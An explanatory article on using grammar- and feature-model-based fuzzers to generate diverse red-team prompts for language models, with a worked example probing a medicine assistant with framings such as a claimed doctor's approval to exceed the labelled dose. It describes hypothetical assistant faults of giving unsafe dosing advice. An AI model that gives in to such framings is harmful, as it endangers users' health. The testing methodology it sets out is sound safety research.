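# Can specification-guaranteeing fuzzers produce more diverse red-team prompts than people or unguided generation?

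## What is being compared, and what would "more diverse" mean?

Fuzzing tests software by using a program, the fuzzer, to feed it a long stream of generated inputs and record which ones make it misbehave. Red-teaming a language model has a similar aim. People or programs send the model prompts meant to draw out answers it should not give, and note which prompts succeed. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some experts consider attacking a model through prompts closer to stress testing software than to red-teaming as traditionally practised in cybersecurity.

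Model-based fuzzing generates every input from an explicit description of what inputs may look like, so no input can fall outside that description. Red-team prompts for language models can also come from people, who write or select them, or from language models, which produce them on request. Whether model-based fuzzing gives a more diverse set than either depends a good deal on what "diverse" means.

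### Fuzzing and grammars

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to Miller and colleagues, who used it in 1990 for a program that sent random characters to other programs. The survey defines fuzzing as running a program, called the system under test, on inputs from a space that extends beyond what the program expects. A separate component, the oracle, decides whether a run counts as a failure. The oracles in early fuzzers checked only whether the program had crashed.

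Purely random inputs rarely get past a program's input checks. If a program checks whether a 32-bit number equals 42, a random guess passes about once in 4.3 billion tries. Random bytes will almost never form a valid MP3 file, so a music player rejects them and the code that processes valid files goes untested.

Mutation-based fuzzing gets round this by starting from inputs that already work, such as a real MP3 file, and altering them slightly, for example by flipping some bits, deleting a block or splicing in a piece of another file. Model-based fuzzing builds each input from a description of the format. The *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021), from the US standards institute NIST, compare the work each method takes. Mutation needs little or no description of the input's structure and is easy to set up. Generating inputs from a description tests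 more deeply because the inputs pass a program's validity checks, but it typically takes far more time and expertise to prepare. Using this method with language models takes the same kind of work, since somebody has to write the description.

The description is usually a grammar, which consists of a start symbol and rules for replacing symbols with text or more symbols. The Fuzzing Book's *Fuzzing with Grammars* gives one for US telephone numbers. A number consists of an area code in parentheses, an exchange, a hyphen and a line number. The area code and the exchange are each a digit from 2 to 9 followed by any two digits, and the line number is any four digits. The generator begins with the start symbol, replaces each symbol with a randomly chosen alternative, and stops when only text remains, for instance (692)449-5179. The grammar has seven rules and can produce 6.4 billion numbers, all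 well formed.

A well-formed phone number fits the grammar but may not reach anyone. The Fuzzing Book also has a grammar for its own title, and one result, about generating software tests "for Robustness and Robustness", follows every rule despite the repetition. Such grammars can't easily express some requirements. Zeller (2024), in *Advances in Language-Based Testing*, gives the example of program code in which every name must be declared before its first use. Testers handle these requirements by adding constraints to the grammar. The next section discusses how a generator can satisfy them and still be random.

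### Red-teaming and three sources of prompts

NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry defines the practice as organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a red team, unlike a fixed benchmark, can adapt its inputs to the system it is testing. It adds that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

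Red-teaming instructions vary widely in how specific they are. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 instances of red teaming, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a bare request to make the AI behave badly to a named area of risk with its own list of subcategories. Most work concerns a single prompt and a single reply. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 22 practitioners, of whom 19 worked this way and three described conversations of several turns.

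A hand-built suite is a fixed set of prompts that people have written or selected. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners build theirs by reworking existing datasets, starting from scratch, or collecting what people typed when they tried to break a model. Reuse is common (ten of the 22 practitioners), and it carries over any redundancy in the old set. One interviewee had worked with BeaverTails, a collection of malicious questions. It lists more than 100 harmful actions, but he found most entries reworded the same few.

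Unguided generation means asking a language model for test prompts without giving it a list of features to vary, a coverage target or feedback on earlier attempts. The first step of the experiment by Feffer and colleagues comes close to this. They gave a model a set of red-teaming instructions, asked for 20 prompts, and repeated the request until they had 100. Those prompts failed when sent unchanged, so the researchers refined them with an algorithm that rewrites a prompt based on the target's replies, and the generation was no longer unguided. Zeller lists a bias towards common inputs as a weakness of both ordinary fuzzers and language models. If he is right, unguided prompts should be similar to one another, but he states this bias as an expectation and doesn't measure it in red-team prompts.

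The third source is a model-based generator, which for prompts usually works from a feature model rather than a grammar. A feature model lists factors, the values each factor may take, and rules about which values may go together. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system of this kind for testing in-car assistants and the safety of general language models. Its features cover content, style and small disturbances such as misspellings. One rule, for example, removes the choice of cuisine when the driver is looking for a car repair shop. Another language model then turns the chosen values into a sentence, a step known as realisation. STELLAR also steers its choices towards combinations that have caused failures, though every test still starts from the feature model.

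### A worked example

For example, an assistant might answer questions about over-the-counter medicines under a rule that it must not recommend more than the labelled dose. The label sets both the size of a dose and the time between doses, so advising someone to take the next dose too early also breaks the rule. A tester might describe the questions using four factors.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
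| Speaker (4) | adult asking for themselves; parent asking for a child; carer asking for an elderly relative; nurse asking for a patient |
| Medicine (5) | paracetamol; ibuprofen; an antihistamine; aspirin; a sleeping tablet |
| Request type (3) | the largest dose; how soon to take the next dose; whether to make up a missed dose |
| Framing (6) | plain question; severe pain; claim that a doctor approved more; scene in a story; false belief about the label; demand for a number without explanation |

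That makes 4 × 5 × 3 × 6 = 360 combinations. The example treats aspirin and the sleeping tablet as adult-only, so one rule excludes combinations that pair either medicine with the speaker "parent asking for a child". The rule removes 1 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 combinations and leaves 324.

Many different prompts could express each combination. "Parent, paracetamol, next dose, plain question" might become "My daughter had paracetamol at noon, when can she have some more?" or something longer and less tidy. At five seconds a test, testing one prompt for each of the 324 combinations would take 27 minutes. Real feature models soon become too large to test every combination. Sorokin and colleagues calculate that eight features with five values each give over 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to test at the same speed, and one of their navigation models has over 11 million. A generator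 then has to sample combinations, so the diversity of the sample matters in practice.

### What a generator can guarantee

The table and its one rule form an input specification, which defines exactly what inputs the generator may produce. "Never recommend more than the labelled dose" belongs to a behaviour specification, which defines how the system under test should respond. A model-based generator can guarantee that every test it produces satisfies the input specification, but it cannot determine whether the system's reply is acceptable.

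Sorokin and colleagues separate the two in their formal definition of a testing problem, *P* = (*AUT*, *D*, *F*, *O*). *AUT* is the application under test, and *D* is the space of possible inputs. *F* assigns each input scores for how well it exposes bad behaviour, and *O*, the oracle, turns those scores into a verdict of 0 or 1. Even a completely precise description of *D* does not guarantee a good *O*.

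Conventional fuzzing often has a usable behaviour specification without anyone writing one, because a crash is plainly a failure and the operating system reports it. Some memory errors still go unnoticed when the program runs to the end and returns a wrong result. A language model returns fluent text whether its advice is sound or dangerous, so somebody has to define what counts as a failure, and many researchers do not. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm, while only five developed their own.

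The medicine assistant is a comparatively easy case because a label contains numbers, but applying the oracle can still require judgement. For example, a reply might give the correct limit and add that doctors sometimes prescribe more. Someone must then judge whether that counts as recommending a higher dose, however carefully the question was chosen.

The choice of input specification can exclude important questions. The rule about parents exists because an adult-only medicine has no labelled dose for a child, so the oracle would have no number to check against. But a parent may well ask about aspirin for a feverish child, and the assistant's answer could matter more there than in any of the remaining 324 combinations. Because every prompt is guaranteed to meet the specification, the suite will never contain that question. For the same problem in software testing, The Fuzzing Book suggests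 mutating inputs after a grammar generates them, because slightly invalid inputs often expose errors that valid ones miss.

### Three senses of "more diverse"

Input diversity is how much the prompts differ from one another, for example in wording or meaning. Coverage is the share of the feature model that a suite has exercised. Testers often measure it as *t*-way coverage, the share of all value combinations for any *t* factors that appear in at least one test. With *t* = 2, the medicine model has 119 pairs of values. The rule about parents forbids two of them, leaving 117 to cover. Failure diversity is how many different kinds of failure the tests reveal.

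The three can differ. For example, the assistant might have exactly two faults, both of which depend only on the features, not the wording. It gives in whenever the speaker claims that a doctor approved more, which affects 54 of the 324 combinations. It also suggests too short a gap when anyone asks a plain question about the next dose of ibuprofen, which affects four combinations, one for each speaker. We can compare three suites on this assistant.

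| Suite | Wording | Pairs covered | Failing prompts | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 324 prompts, one per combination, all from one sentence pattern | almost identical | 117 of 117 | 58 | 2 |
| 54 prompts, one for each combination with the claim of a doctor's approval, each in its own words | highly varied | 57 of 117 | 54 | 1 |
| 2 prompts, one aimed at each fault | two unlike prompts | 12 of 117 | 2 | 2 |

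The suite with one sentence pattern is monotonous to read but has complete coverage. The 54 varied prompts succeed every time but miss the ibuprofen fault. Two prompts match the largest suite on failure diversity, but only a tester who already knew the faults could have written them. Input diversity and coverage are useful in practice because testers can calculate them before running any tests, whereas failure diversity requires the replies, an oracle and a way to sort failures into kinds.

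In fuzzing, a count of failing inputs can be a misleading measure of how many bugs were found. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) took 57,142 inputs that crashed a small utility called cxxfilt, ran each on 812 versions of the program, and noted which version stopped the crash. Nine distinct bug fixes stopped nearly all the crashes. One bug accounted for 31,103 of the inputs and another for two. The runs that produced the most crashing inputs did not reliably find the most bugs.

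Experiments on language models suggest the same thing. Among the attack methods compared in *OpenRT* (2026), one succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2 with prompts that scored low on diversity, while another that explored more broadly succeeded 11% of the time. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, found that rewarding diversity during the search produced fewer failures but a wider range of failure types. Red-teaming papers mostly report success rates, which tend to hide this tradeoff. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported an attack success rate and 11 evaluated the diversity of the attacks.

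Sorting failures into kinds is harder for language models than for programs. In the cxxfilt experiment, two inputs counted as revealing the same bug if the same fix worked for both. When no fix is available, fuzzing researchers commonly group crashes by signature. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) uses a signature that combines the class of error with the sequence of function calls that led to it. An overdose recommendation has no such signature. A tester might count the two faults above as one kind of failure (too much medicine), as two, or as dozens if failures are split by speaker and medicine, and the suite's failure diversity would depend on that choice.

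Coverage is the easiest of the three to calculate, but it measures only what the tester thought to list. If the assistant fails only when the question is in Spanish, or when the speaker leads up to it over several messages, a suite can cover all 117 pairs and still miss the fault. Hand-built suites have the same weakness, though it is harder to see. The practitioners who spoke to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues often judged a dataset diverse because it had examples in every category of an existing taxonomy, and they rarely asked whether the taxonomy was complete.

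## How can a generator be random and still guarantee its specification?

A generator can guarantee its specification by choosing at random from only the inputs the specification allows. In practice, valid inputs may be so rare that the generator has to target them, which usually makes some valid inputs much more likely than others.

A generator is sound if every input it can produce satisfies the specification, and complete if it can produce every input that does. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a generator can be both and still test badly, because neither property determines how often it produces each input.

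### Generate and reject

The simplest method draws inputs without regard to the specification, checks each one and discards the failures. For the medicine assistant, a generator could choose the speaker, medicine, request type and framing independently, then discard any draw that pairs a parent with aspirin or the sleeping tablet. It would keep 324 of every 360 draws on average. All 360 combinations are equally likely before the check, so each of the 324 valid combinations has a 1/324 probability of being the output.

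Rejection works badly when valid inputs are rare. *The Search for Constrained Random Generators* (Goldstein, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a binary search tree, a branching structure that keeps smaller numbers to the left of each node and larger ones to the right. Ten different numbers can be placed in a tree of a given shape in 3,628,800 ways, only one of which is valid. A generator that placed them at random would discard millions of trees, on average, for each one it kept.

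An experienced programmer would write a generator that builds only valid trees, so it never has to discard any. The generator keeps track of the range of numbers allowed at each point. It picks a number from that range for the node, passes the lower part of the range to the left branch and the upper part to the right, and stops when a range is empty.

Building valid inputs directly can change the odds, though. A medicine generator might choose one of the four speakers first, then choose only among the medicines allowed for that speaker. A quarter of the tests now have a parent as the speaker, but parents have only 54 valid combinations, against 90 for each other speaker. So each parent combination has a probability of 1/216, and every other combination 1/360. The generator still guarantees its specification, but the balance of the suite is different.

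### Expand a grammar at random

Grammar-based fuzzers also build inputs directly. The standard random fuzzer in *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation* (2025) chooses among the alternatives for a symbol with equal probability. Past a depth of three, it takes the shortest route to a finished input, since otherwise some expansions might never end. The method is fast because it doesn't need to run the system under test. A simple grammar generator produces thousands to millions of inputs per minute, according to *Sample-Free Learning of Input Grammars for Comprehensive Software Fuzzing* (2018).

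A fuzzer that chooses evenly among a grammar's rules rarely produces every input with equal probability. Suppose the first rule offers two branches, one leading to 2 possible strings and the other to 98. A fuzzer that picks each branch half the time, and then picks evenly within it, gives each string in the small branch a probability of 1/4 and each string in the large branch a probability of 1/196. Uniform sampling would give every string a probability of 1/100. In 100 draws, this fuzzer produces about 41 different strings on average, while uniform sampling produces about 63.

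Rules that refer to themselves can skew the results much further. Ng and colleagues describe a generator for whole numbers that is equally likely to return 0 or to generate another number and add 1. It is sound and complete, but half its output is 0, and it produces a number above 30 only about once in two billion tries. Testing with it would almost certainly miss a bug that appears only with larger numbers. They also prove that a similar generator for heaps (trees whose values never decrease on the way down) returns an empty heap half the time. Its average running time is still infinite because it occasionally produces an enormous heap.

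Some fuzzers use probabilities learned from sample inputs instead of choosing evenly. *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation* reports that the generated inputs then resemble the samples. This helps a tester who wants realistic inputs, but the generated inputs also overrepresent whatever the samples do.

### Count derivations to sample uniformly

To sample uniformly, a generator needs the number of inputs each option can lead to before it chooses one. In the example above, it would pick the small branch 2% of the time and the large one 98% of the time, giving every string a probability of 1/100.

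Dreyfus, Héam and Kouchnarenko (2013), in *Random Grammar-based Testing for Covering All Non-Terminals*, explain how to do this for a grammar whose rules refer back to themselves. The method counts derivation trees, which record the rules that produced an input, and measures a tree's size by its number of nodes. Their small example has one symbol, X, which can become two Xs, the letter a or the letter b. There are two trees of size 2, an X above either letter. A larger tree consists of a top node and two subtrees, so the number of trees of size *k* is

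x(*k*) = Σ x(*i*) · x(*j*), over all *i* + *j* = *k* − 1.

This gives 4 trees of size 5, 16 of size 8, and none of the sizes in between.

The generator then works from the top down. For a tree of size 8, it must start by turning X into two Xs, which leaves seven nodes to divide between them. The only workable divisions are 2 and 5, or 5 and 2. Each accounts for 8 of the 16 trees, so the generator picks each with probability 1/2. It repeats the procedure inside the two subtrees, choosing from 2 possible trees for one and 4 for the other, so every complete tree has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16.

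Choosing derivation trees uniformly gives a uniform choice of strings only if every string has the same number of trees. In an ambiguous grammar, some strings have more than one tree, and a string with five trees comes up five times as often as a string with one. Correcting this bias exactly is hard in general, but *Random Graph Generation in Context-Free Graph Languages* (2024), which extends uniform sampling from strings to graphs, cites an older algorithm that samples strings approximately uniformly even when the grammar is ambiguous.

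Uniform sampling has a weakness too, because it rarely draws from small branches. In 100 uniform draws from the grammar whose branches contain 2 and 98 strings, there is a 13% chance that neither string from the small branch appears. If only those two strings reach some part of the program, missing them leaves that part untested.

Dreyfus and colleagues therefore combine sampling with a coverage target. The generator first picks an element of the grammar to cover, choosing element *e* with probability π(*e*), and then samples uniformly among the inputs that contain it. The best probabilities are those that maximise *p*, the chance of covering the element that is hardest to hit, subject to

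*p* ≤ Σ π(*e*) · p(*e*, *f*) / p(*e*) for every element *f*.

Here p(*e*) is the chance that a uniformly drawn input covers *e*, and p(*e*, *f*) is the chance that it covers both *e* and *f*. If the elements are the two branches of the example, the solution is to pick each branch half the time. This gives the same odds as the naive fuzzer, 1/4 and 1/196. Those odds are a defect if the tester wants variety among strings rather than among branches.

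### Solve constraints

Constraints cover requirements that a grammar can't easily express. Without them, a fuzzer may produce inputs that have correct syntax but are unusable, like a database query in *ExplainFuzz* (2026) with problems such as malformed subqueries. A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy all the constraints.

A solver returns only valid answers, but it needs to find just one, and it may find similar ones each time. Goldstein and colleagues describe a method that prevents exact repeats by requiring each new valid input to differ from the earlier ones. For the medicine assistant, this method could still produce all six framings of one question before changing the speaker.

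The search also adds work to every test. Goldstein and colleagues note that this work can grow exponentially, while a generator that builds valid inputs directly often does work proportional to the input's size. But Ng and colleagues cite a result that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, some kinds of specification have no efficient generator. For those, the tester has to use rejection or accept a narrower range of inputs.

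### Make randomness part of the specification

In all these methods, the probabilities follow from how the generator works. Control improvisation instead makes them a requirement that the generator must meet. *Control Improvisation* (Fremont, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) took the idea from software that improvises jazz, which has much the same requirements as a fuzzer. The melodies must obey the rules of harmony, should usually stay close to a reference tune, and should differ from one performance to the next.

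The definition has three parts:

- **Hard constraint:** every output is valid, with probability 1.
- **Soft constraint:** an output has some further preferred property with probability at least 1 − ε.
- **Randomness:** the probability of every valid output lies between a lower bound λ and an upper bound ρ.

A λ above zero ensures that every valid input can appear, and a small ρ keeps any single input from appearing too often. If both equal 1 divided by the number of valid inputs, the generator must sample uniformly. An earlier version of the theory, by Fremont, Donzé and colleagues (2014), had only the upper bound, ρ, because a generator with very many valid outputs may not need to be able to produce all of them.

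Some combinations of these requirements are impossible to meet. If *n* is the number of valid outputs and *a* the number that also have the preferred property, a suitable generator exists exactly when

- 1/ρ ≤ *n* ≤ 1/λ,
- (1 − ε)/ρ ≤ *a*, and
- *n* − *a* ≤ ε/λ.

These conditions follow from adding up probabilities. The probabilities of the *n* outputs must sum to 1, and each must lie between λ and ρ, so *n*ρ has to be at least 1 and *n*λ at most 1. The preferred outputs must have a total probability of at least 1 − ε, with none above ρ, so there must be enough of them. The rest can have a total probability of at most ε, with none below λ, so there cannot be too many of them.

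Fremont and colleagues also prove that the conditions are sufficient, by constructing a generator that meets them. It puts the preferred outputs in one list and the rest in another, tosses a weighted coin to choose a list, and picks an output from that list, with each equally likely. If any suitable generator exists, then one of this simple form also exists.

The medicine assistant has *n* = 324. If the tester wants at least 90% of the tests to use one of the five framings that are not plain questions, then *a* = 270, the other 54 combinations are plain questions, and ε = 0.1. If each combination must also have a probability between 1/1,000 and 1/200, all the conditions hold, because 324 lies between 200 and 1,000, 270 is more than 0.9 × 200 = 180, and 54 is less than 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. One suitable generator gives each plain question the minimum probability of 1/1,000, or 5.4% in total,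 and splits the remaining 94.6% evenly among the 270 others, at about 1/285 each.

Small changes to the specification can make it impossible to satisfy. If every combination must appear on average at least once in 400 tests, the 54 plain questions need 13.5% of the tests, but the soft constraint allows them only 10%. A tester might also want 90% of tests to include the claim that a doctor approved more, because that framing has worked before. Only 54 combinations include the claim, and if each can make up at most 1/200 of the tests, together they can make up at most 27%. To reach 90%, the tester would have to raise that limit to 1/60. The tester can calculate this tradeoff between concentration and variety before generating any prompts.

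Counting is trivial for a short list like this one, but for larger specifications its difficulty determines whether the method is practical. Fremont and colleagues give efficient algorithms for specifications that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check, and for combining one such specification with an unambiguous grammar. The problem is at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient algorithm if the grammar is ambiguous, or if the hard and soft constraints each have their own grammar.

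Limiting the probability of each individual output does not ensure variety between kinds of output. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (Gittis, Vin and Fremont, 2022) describes a patrolling robot that can cross a large room by a million paths or a small room by a thousand. If the robot chooses uniformly among all the paths, it enters the large room 99.9% of the time, so an intruder who cares only about the room can almost always predict which one it will enter.

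They solve this by giving every output a label, such as the room, and setting separate bounds on the probability of each label and of each output within a label. They also allow a limit on the average of a measure such as test length. They suggest using the method on software that handles network connections, where uniform sampling would rarely produce clean endings because there are many more ways for a connection to fail than to end cleanly.

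In the medicine example, uniform sampling makes a parent the speaker in one test in six, because parents have fewer valid combinations. A tester could label each combination by its speaker and require every label to have a probability of at least 20%. Each parent combination would then need a probability of at least 1/270 on average. The tester still has to decide which labels matter, and balancing the speakers does not balance other features, such as the medicines. Fremont and colleagues considered requiring a minimum distance between outputs instead, but left it out so that the theory would not depend on a way to measure distance.

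### Build a fuzzer from a contract

So far the generator has chosen its whole input in advance. A fuzzer that exchanges messages with a server can't do that, because whether a message is valid may depend on the server's last reply. *Reactive Control Improvisation* (Fremont and Seshia, 2018) warns that adding randomness to such a program afterwards can easily break its correctness. In its version of the theory, the generator must be able to produce at least 1/ρ different valid sequences whatever the other side does. It is not enough for that many to exist.

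*Synthesis of Infinite-State Systems with Random Behavior* (Katis, Fedyukovich and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that automatically builds interactive fuzzers from a contract. The contract states what the fuzzer may assume about its surroundings and what its output must satisfy. The tool first looks for the situations from which the fuzzer will always have a valid next move. It starts with all situations, removes any from which the surroundings could force a violation, and repeats until there are none left to remove. If a permitted starting situation remains, the contract is achievable.

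The tool then has to produce a program that makes the moves. Earlier versions used one fixed valid value for each output. Katis and colleagues collect the conditions on each output and work out its highest lower limit, its lowest upper limit and any values it must avoid. If the conditions leave only one value, the program uses it. Otherwise the program calls a random number generator restricted to the proven range, so the output always satisfies the contract.

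Their worked example is a robot on a line that must never go below position 0. On each turn the environment shifts it by −1, 0 or 1, and then the robot moves by −1, 0 or 1. If the environment leaves it at −1, the robot has to step right, but at 1 or above every move is safe. The older method fixed a single move for those safe positions, while the new one chooses among all three at random. In a related simulation on a grid with a pursuer, the random controller visited every position in under 250 turns, while the fixed one had visited 30% after 1,000.

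The proof covers only validity. Katis and colleagues say they guarantee nothing about how random the behaviour is, and they leave the choice of random number generator to the engineer. A "random" function that always returned the lowest permitted value would satisfy the contract. Their printed program for the robot also misses some safe behaviour, because it always stays put when the environment leaves the robot at 0, although a step right would be safe too.

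They tested the method on ten programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a DARPA competition in automated security. They compared it with AFL, a widely used mutation-based fuzzer, and its extension AFLFast, each run with and without sample inputs to start from. Each run lasted nine hours. The synthesised fuzzers crashed seven of the ten programs, including the only three that AFL and AFLFast crashed.

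The results for code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests ran, were more mixed.

| Program | AFL without samples | AFL with samples | Synthesised fuzzer | Crashed by synthesised fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| basic_messaging | 83.76% | 82.48% | 81.21% | yes |
| Dive_Logger | 92.18% | 92.41% | 93.79% | yes |
| Divelogger2 | 80.50% | 87.04% | 83.25% | no |
| Email_System_2 | 78.71% | 92.90% | 84.84% | yes |
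| Movie_Rental_Service | 38.32% | 38.72% | 49.50% | yes |
| Palindrome | 78.13% | 78.13% | 75.00% | yes |
| PTaaS | 71.94% | 78.06% | 74.46% | yes |
| Quadtree_Conways | 67.04% | 84.08% | 64.79% | no |
| SCUBA_Dive_Logging | 80.97% | 80.67% | 83.56% | yes |
| User_Manager | 58.43% | 67.45% | 79.80% | no |

The synthesised fuzzers beat AFL without samples on seven programs, but beat AFL with samples on only four. Katis and colleagues write that their fuzzers came within 4% of the best tool on five of the other six, but by their figures it was four, because they trailed by eight percentage points on the e-mail program. They report one coverage figure per program and tool, without the spread between runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The largest coverage gain over AFL with samples was on User_Manager, which no tool crashed, so higher coverage did not always lead to crashes.

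The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of guaranteed inputs. The researchers ran and closely inspected each program to write its contract, so their fuzzers started with knowledge that AFL lacked. The fuzzers also responded to coverage, because the contract required an invalid input 20% of the time when a test reached no new code. This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to whatever the contract states, including deliberate departures from the program's own format. Synthesis took 1 to 141 seconds per program. Writing the contracts by hand took much longer, and Katis and colleagues give this as the main reason they tested only ten programs.

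### Write the generator automatically

Software can now often write the generator too, if the specification is precise. Goldstein and colleagues built Palamedes, which takes a test for validity and searches for a generator and a proof that the generator is sound and complete. At each step, Palamedes matches part of the test to a rule. If the test is "the value is 1 or 2", the word "or" matches a rule that chooses between two generators, and each half matches a rule that returns a constant. Another rule handles values that depend on earlier ones. For lists and trees, Palamedes takes a test that collapses the structure step by step and reverses it into a generator that builds one. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then verifies the result.

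Palamedes solved 30 of 32 benchmark problems, most of them in under three seconds. The problems ranged from "the value equals 2" to search trees and small programs in a formal language. The two it failed to solve involved lists with and without duplicates. All but three of its generators avoid trial and error while running.

Palamedes ensures the right set of values but does not control their probabilities. Given the test "the value is 1, 2, 3 or 4", it chooses with equal probability between 1 and the rest, then between 2 and the rest, then between 3 and 4. The four values therefore have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Goldstein and colleagues regard tuning these probabilities as a separate, later stage.

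Ng and colleagues supply part of that stage with Basalt, a Lean library that lets programmers prove theorems directly about the code that generates tests. They can prove, for instance, that a feature appears with at least a certain probability, or that the average input size stays below a certain limit. They can also prove that a distribution is poor, though Basalt doesn't fix it.

They tried it on Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Cedar's developers had spent about six months writing a working generator of about 5,400 lines by hand, and had revised it in 39 of the 41 months after its release. For the automated version, an AI model, Claude Opus 5.0, translated Cedar's validity checker into 159 logical relations and proved that they matched the original. A synthesis tool turned these into a generator in 57 seconds. The AI model also proved facts about the generator's probabilities.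 For example, at least 27% of the generated schemas allow more than one kind of access request, provided the settings make such schemas possible. A schema defines the kinds of request that a set of rules must handle.

In a second project, the model itself wrote the generators for Strata, a language used in checking programs. Testing and the proofs together uncovered 37 bugs. The work also exposed a flaw in the generators' first design. The best limit anyone could prove on the average number of loops in a generated program grew explosively with the size setting, and the team changed the design so that the limit no longer grew this way.

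These projects show that writing a generator now takes much less work when exact rules already define validity. Cedar had a program that decided whether an input was valid, and the AI model translated it. A red-teamer who wants varied questions about medicines has no such program to start from.

### What remains outside the guarantee

A medicine generator that returned "parent, paracetamol, next dose, plain question" every time would be sound. Even if it were also complete, it could still return that combination in 99% of the tests. Bounds on probability prevent this, but they apply only to the 324 combinations in the model. The model excludes the question about aspirin for a feverish child, so that question has probability zero under every method described here, including those with machine-checked proofs.

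The probabilities also describe the generator's long-run behaviour, but a suite is a finite sample. If a generator draws uniformly from the 324 combinations, 100 draws contain about 86 different ones on average, and 324 draws contain about 205. A tester who wants all 324 can list them, and one who wants all 117 permitted pairs of values can choose a smaller set that covers them. Random generation is worth using only if it offers something that systematic selection lacks, and the best evidence on whether it does comes from ordinary software testing.

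## Does structured generation beat random generation in ordinary software?

Structured generation clearly beats random generation when the structure separates inputs that fail from inputs that pass; otherwise, the two perform almost equally well. This result comes from a long debate over partition testing, which divides the valid inputs into regions and takes some tests from each, and random testing, which draws from all the valid inputs at once. A feature model also divides inputs into regions, for example by speaker or by medicine, so the result applies to it too.

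*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the debate over random testing to two books. In 1978 Thayer and colleagues recommended random testing for a program's final tests. A year later Myers called it probably the poorest way to choose tests. Myers's view seems more plausible at first, because partition testing uses knowledge about the program and never skips a feature by chance.

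### The chance of finding a failure

Suppose a fraction θ of the valid inputs make the program fail, and a tester draws *n* of them independently, each equally likely. The probability that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − θ)^*n*.

In partition testing, each region has its own failure rate (θ₁, θ₂ and so on) and its own number of tests (*n*₁, *n*₂ and so on). The probability becomes

1 − (1 − θ₁)^*n*₁ · (1 − θ₂)^*n*₂ · … · (1 − θₖ)^*n*ₖ,

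where each factor is the probability that every test in one region passes.

For example, a program's inputs might fall into two regions of equal size, one where 10% of inputs fail and one where none do, so the overall failure rate is 5%. A tester with 20 tests could use them in several ways.

| How the tester uses 20 tests | Calculation | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|
| At random over both regions | 1 − 0.95^20 | 64% |
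| 10 in each region | 1 − 0.9^10 | 65% |
| 2 in the failing region, 18 in the other | 1 − 0.9^2 | 19% |
| 18 in the failing region, 2 in the other | 1 − 0.9^18 | 85% |

The even split barely helps, because random sampling puts about ten tests in the failing region anyway. Both methods find one failing input on average, and the even split only prevents unlucky draws in which most tests land in the other half. The uneven splits make a much bigger difference, but a tester who doesn't know which region fails can't tell whether an uneven split will help or hurt.

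In 1991 Weyuker and Jeng proved that partition testing is never worse than random testing if the input regions are equal in size and get equal numbers of tests. Chen and Yu later extended the result to regions of different sizes, if each gets tests in proportion to its size. They also proved that under any other allocation, some arrangement of the failing inputs gives random testing a better chance of finding a failure.

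Proportional sampling is never more likely than random sampling to miss every failure. With random sampling, the chance that one test passes is the ordinary average of the regions' pass rates, which is (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95 in the example. Proportional sampling replaces this with the geometric mean, √(0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.949, and a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average of the same numbers.

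Chen and colleagues recommend proportional sampling as a cautious strategy for testers who know nothing about where the failures are, and say they never called it the best strategy. The gains are usually small. In the most fine-grained version, a tester divides the inputs into as many equal regions as there are tests and takes one input from each. On published programs with planted errors, this version beat random testing by about 7.5% on average, with results ranging from no significant improvement to 27%.

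In a suite of 108 tests, the medicine generator that chooses the speaker first produces about 27 for each speaker. Parents have fewer valid combinations than the other speakers, so a proportional suite would have 18 tests with parents and 30 with each other speaker. Oversampling parents helps if the assistant fails them more often, but hurts if its faults mainly affect the other speakers. When proportional shares aren't whole numbers of tests, Chen and colleagues suggest giving every region one test, then adding each further test to the region with the lowest sampling rate so far.

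### Why a partition often helps so little

Partition testing works best when the inputs in each region either all fail or all pass. Suppose a program fails on 5% of its inputs, and the inputs are divided into 20 equal regions with one test in each. If the failing inputs fill exactly one region, partition testing is certain to find a failure, while 20 random tests have a 64% chance. If the failing inputs are spread evenly over the regions, both methods have a 64% chance.

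Most partitions fall between these extremes. Duran and Ntafos simulated such cases in 1984 and found only a slight advantage for partition testing. Hamlet and Taylor found this so counterintuitive that they repeated the work with different settings in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990). In the original model, a program has 25 regions with one test each. Each region has a 2% chance of failing on almost every input, and otherwise fails on less than 5% of inputs. In Hamlet and Taylor's trials on this model, partition testing found a failure 68% of the time and random testing 58%.

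In the case that Duran and Ntafos studied, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests. Random testing is therefore more efficient in that case if designing the regions adds more than 28% to the effort per test.

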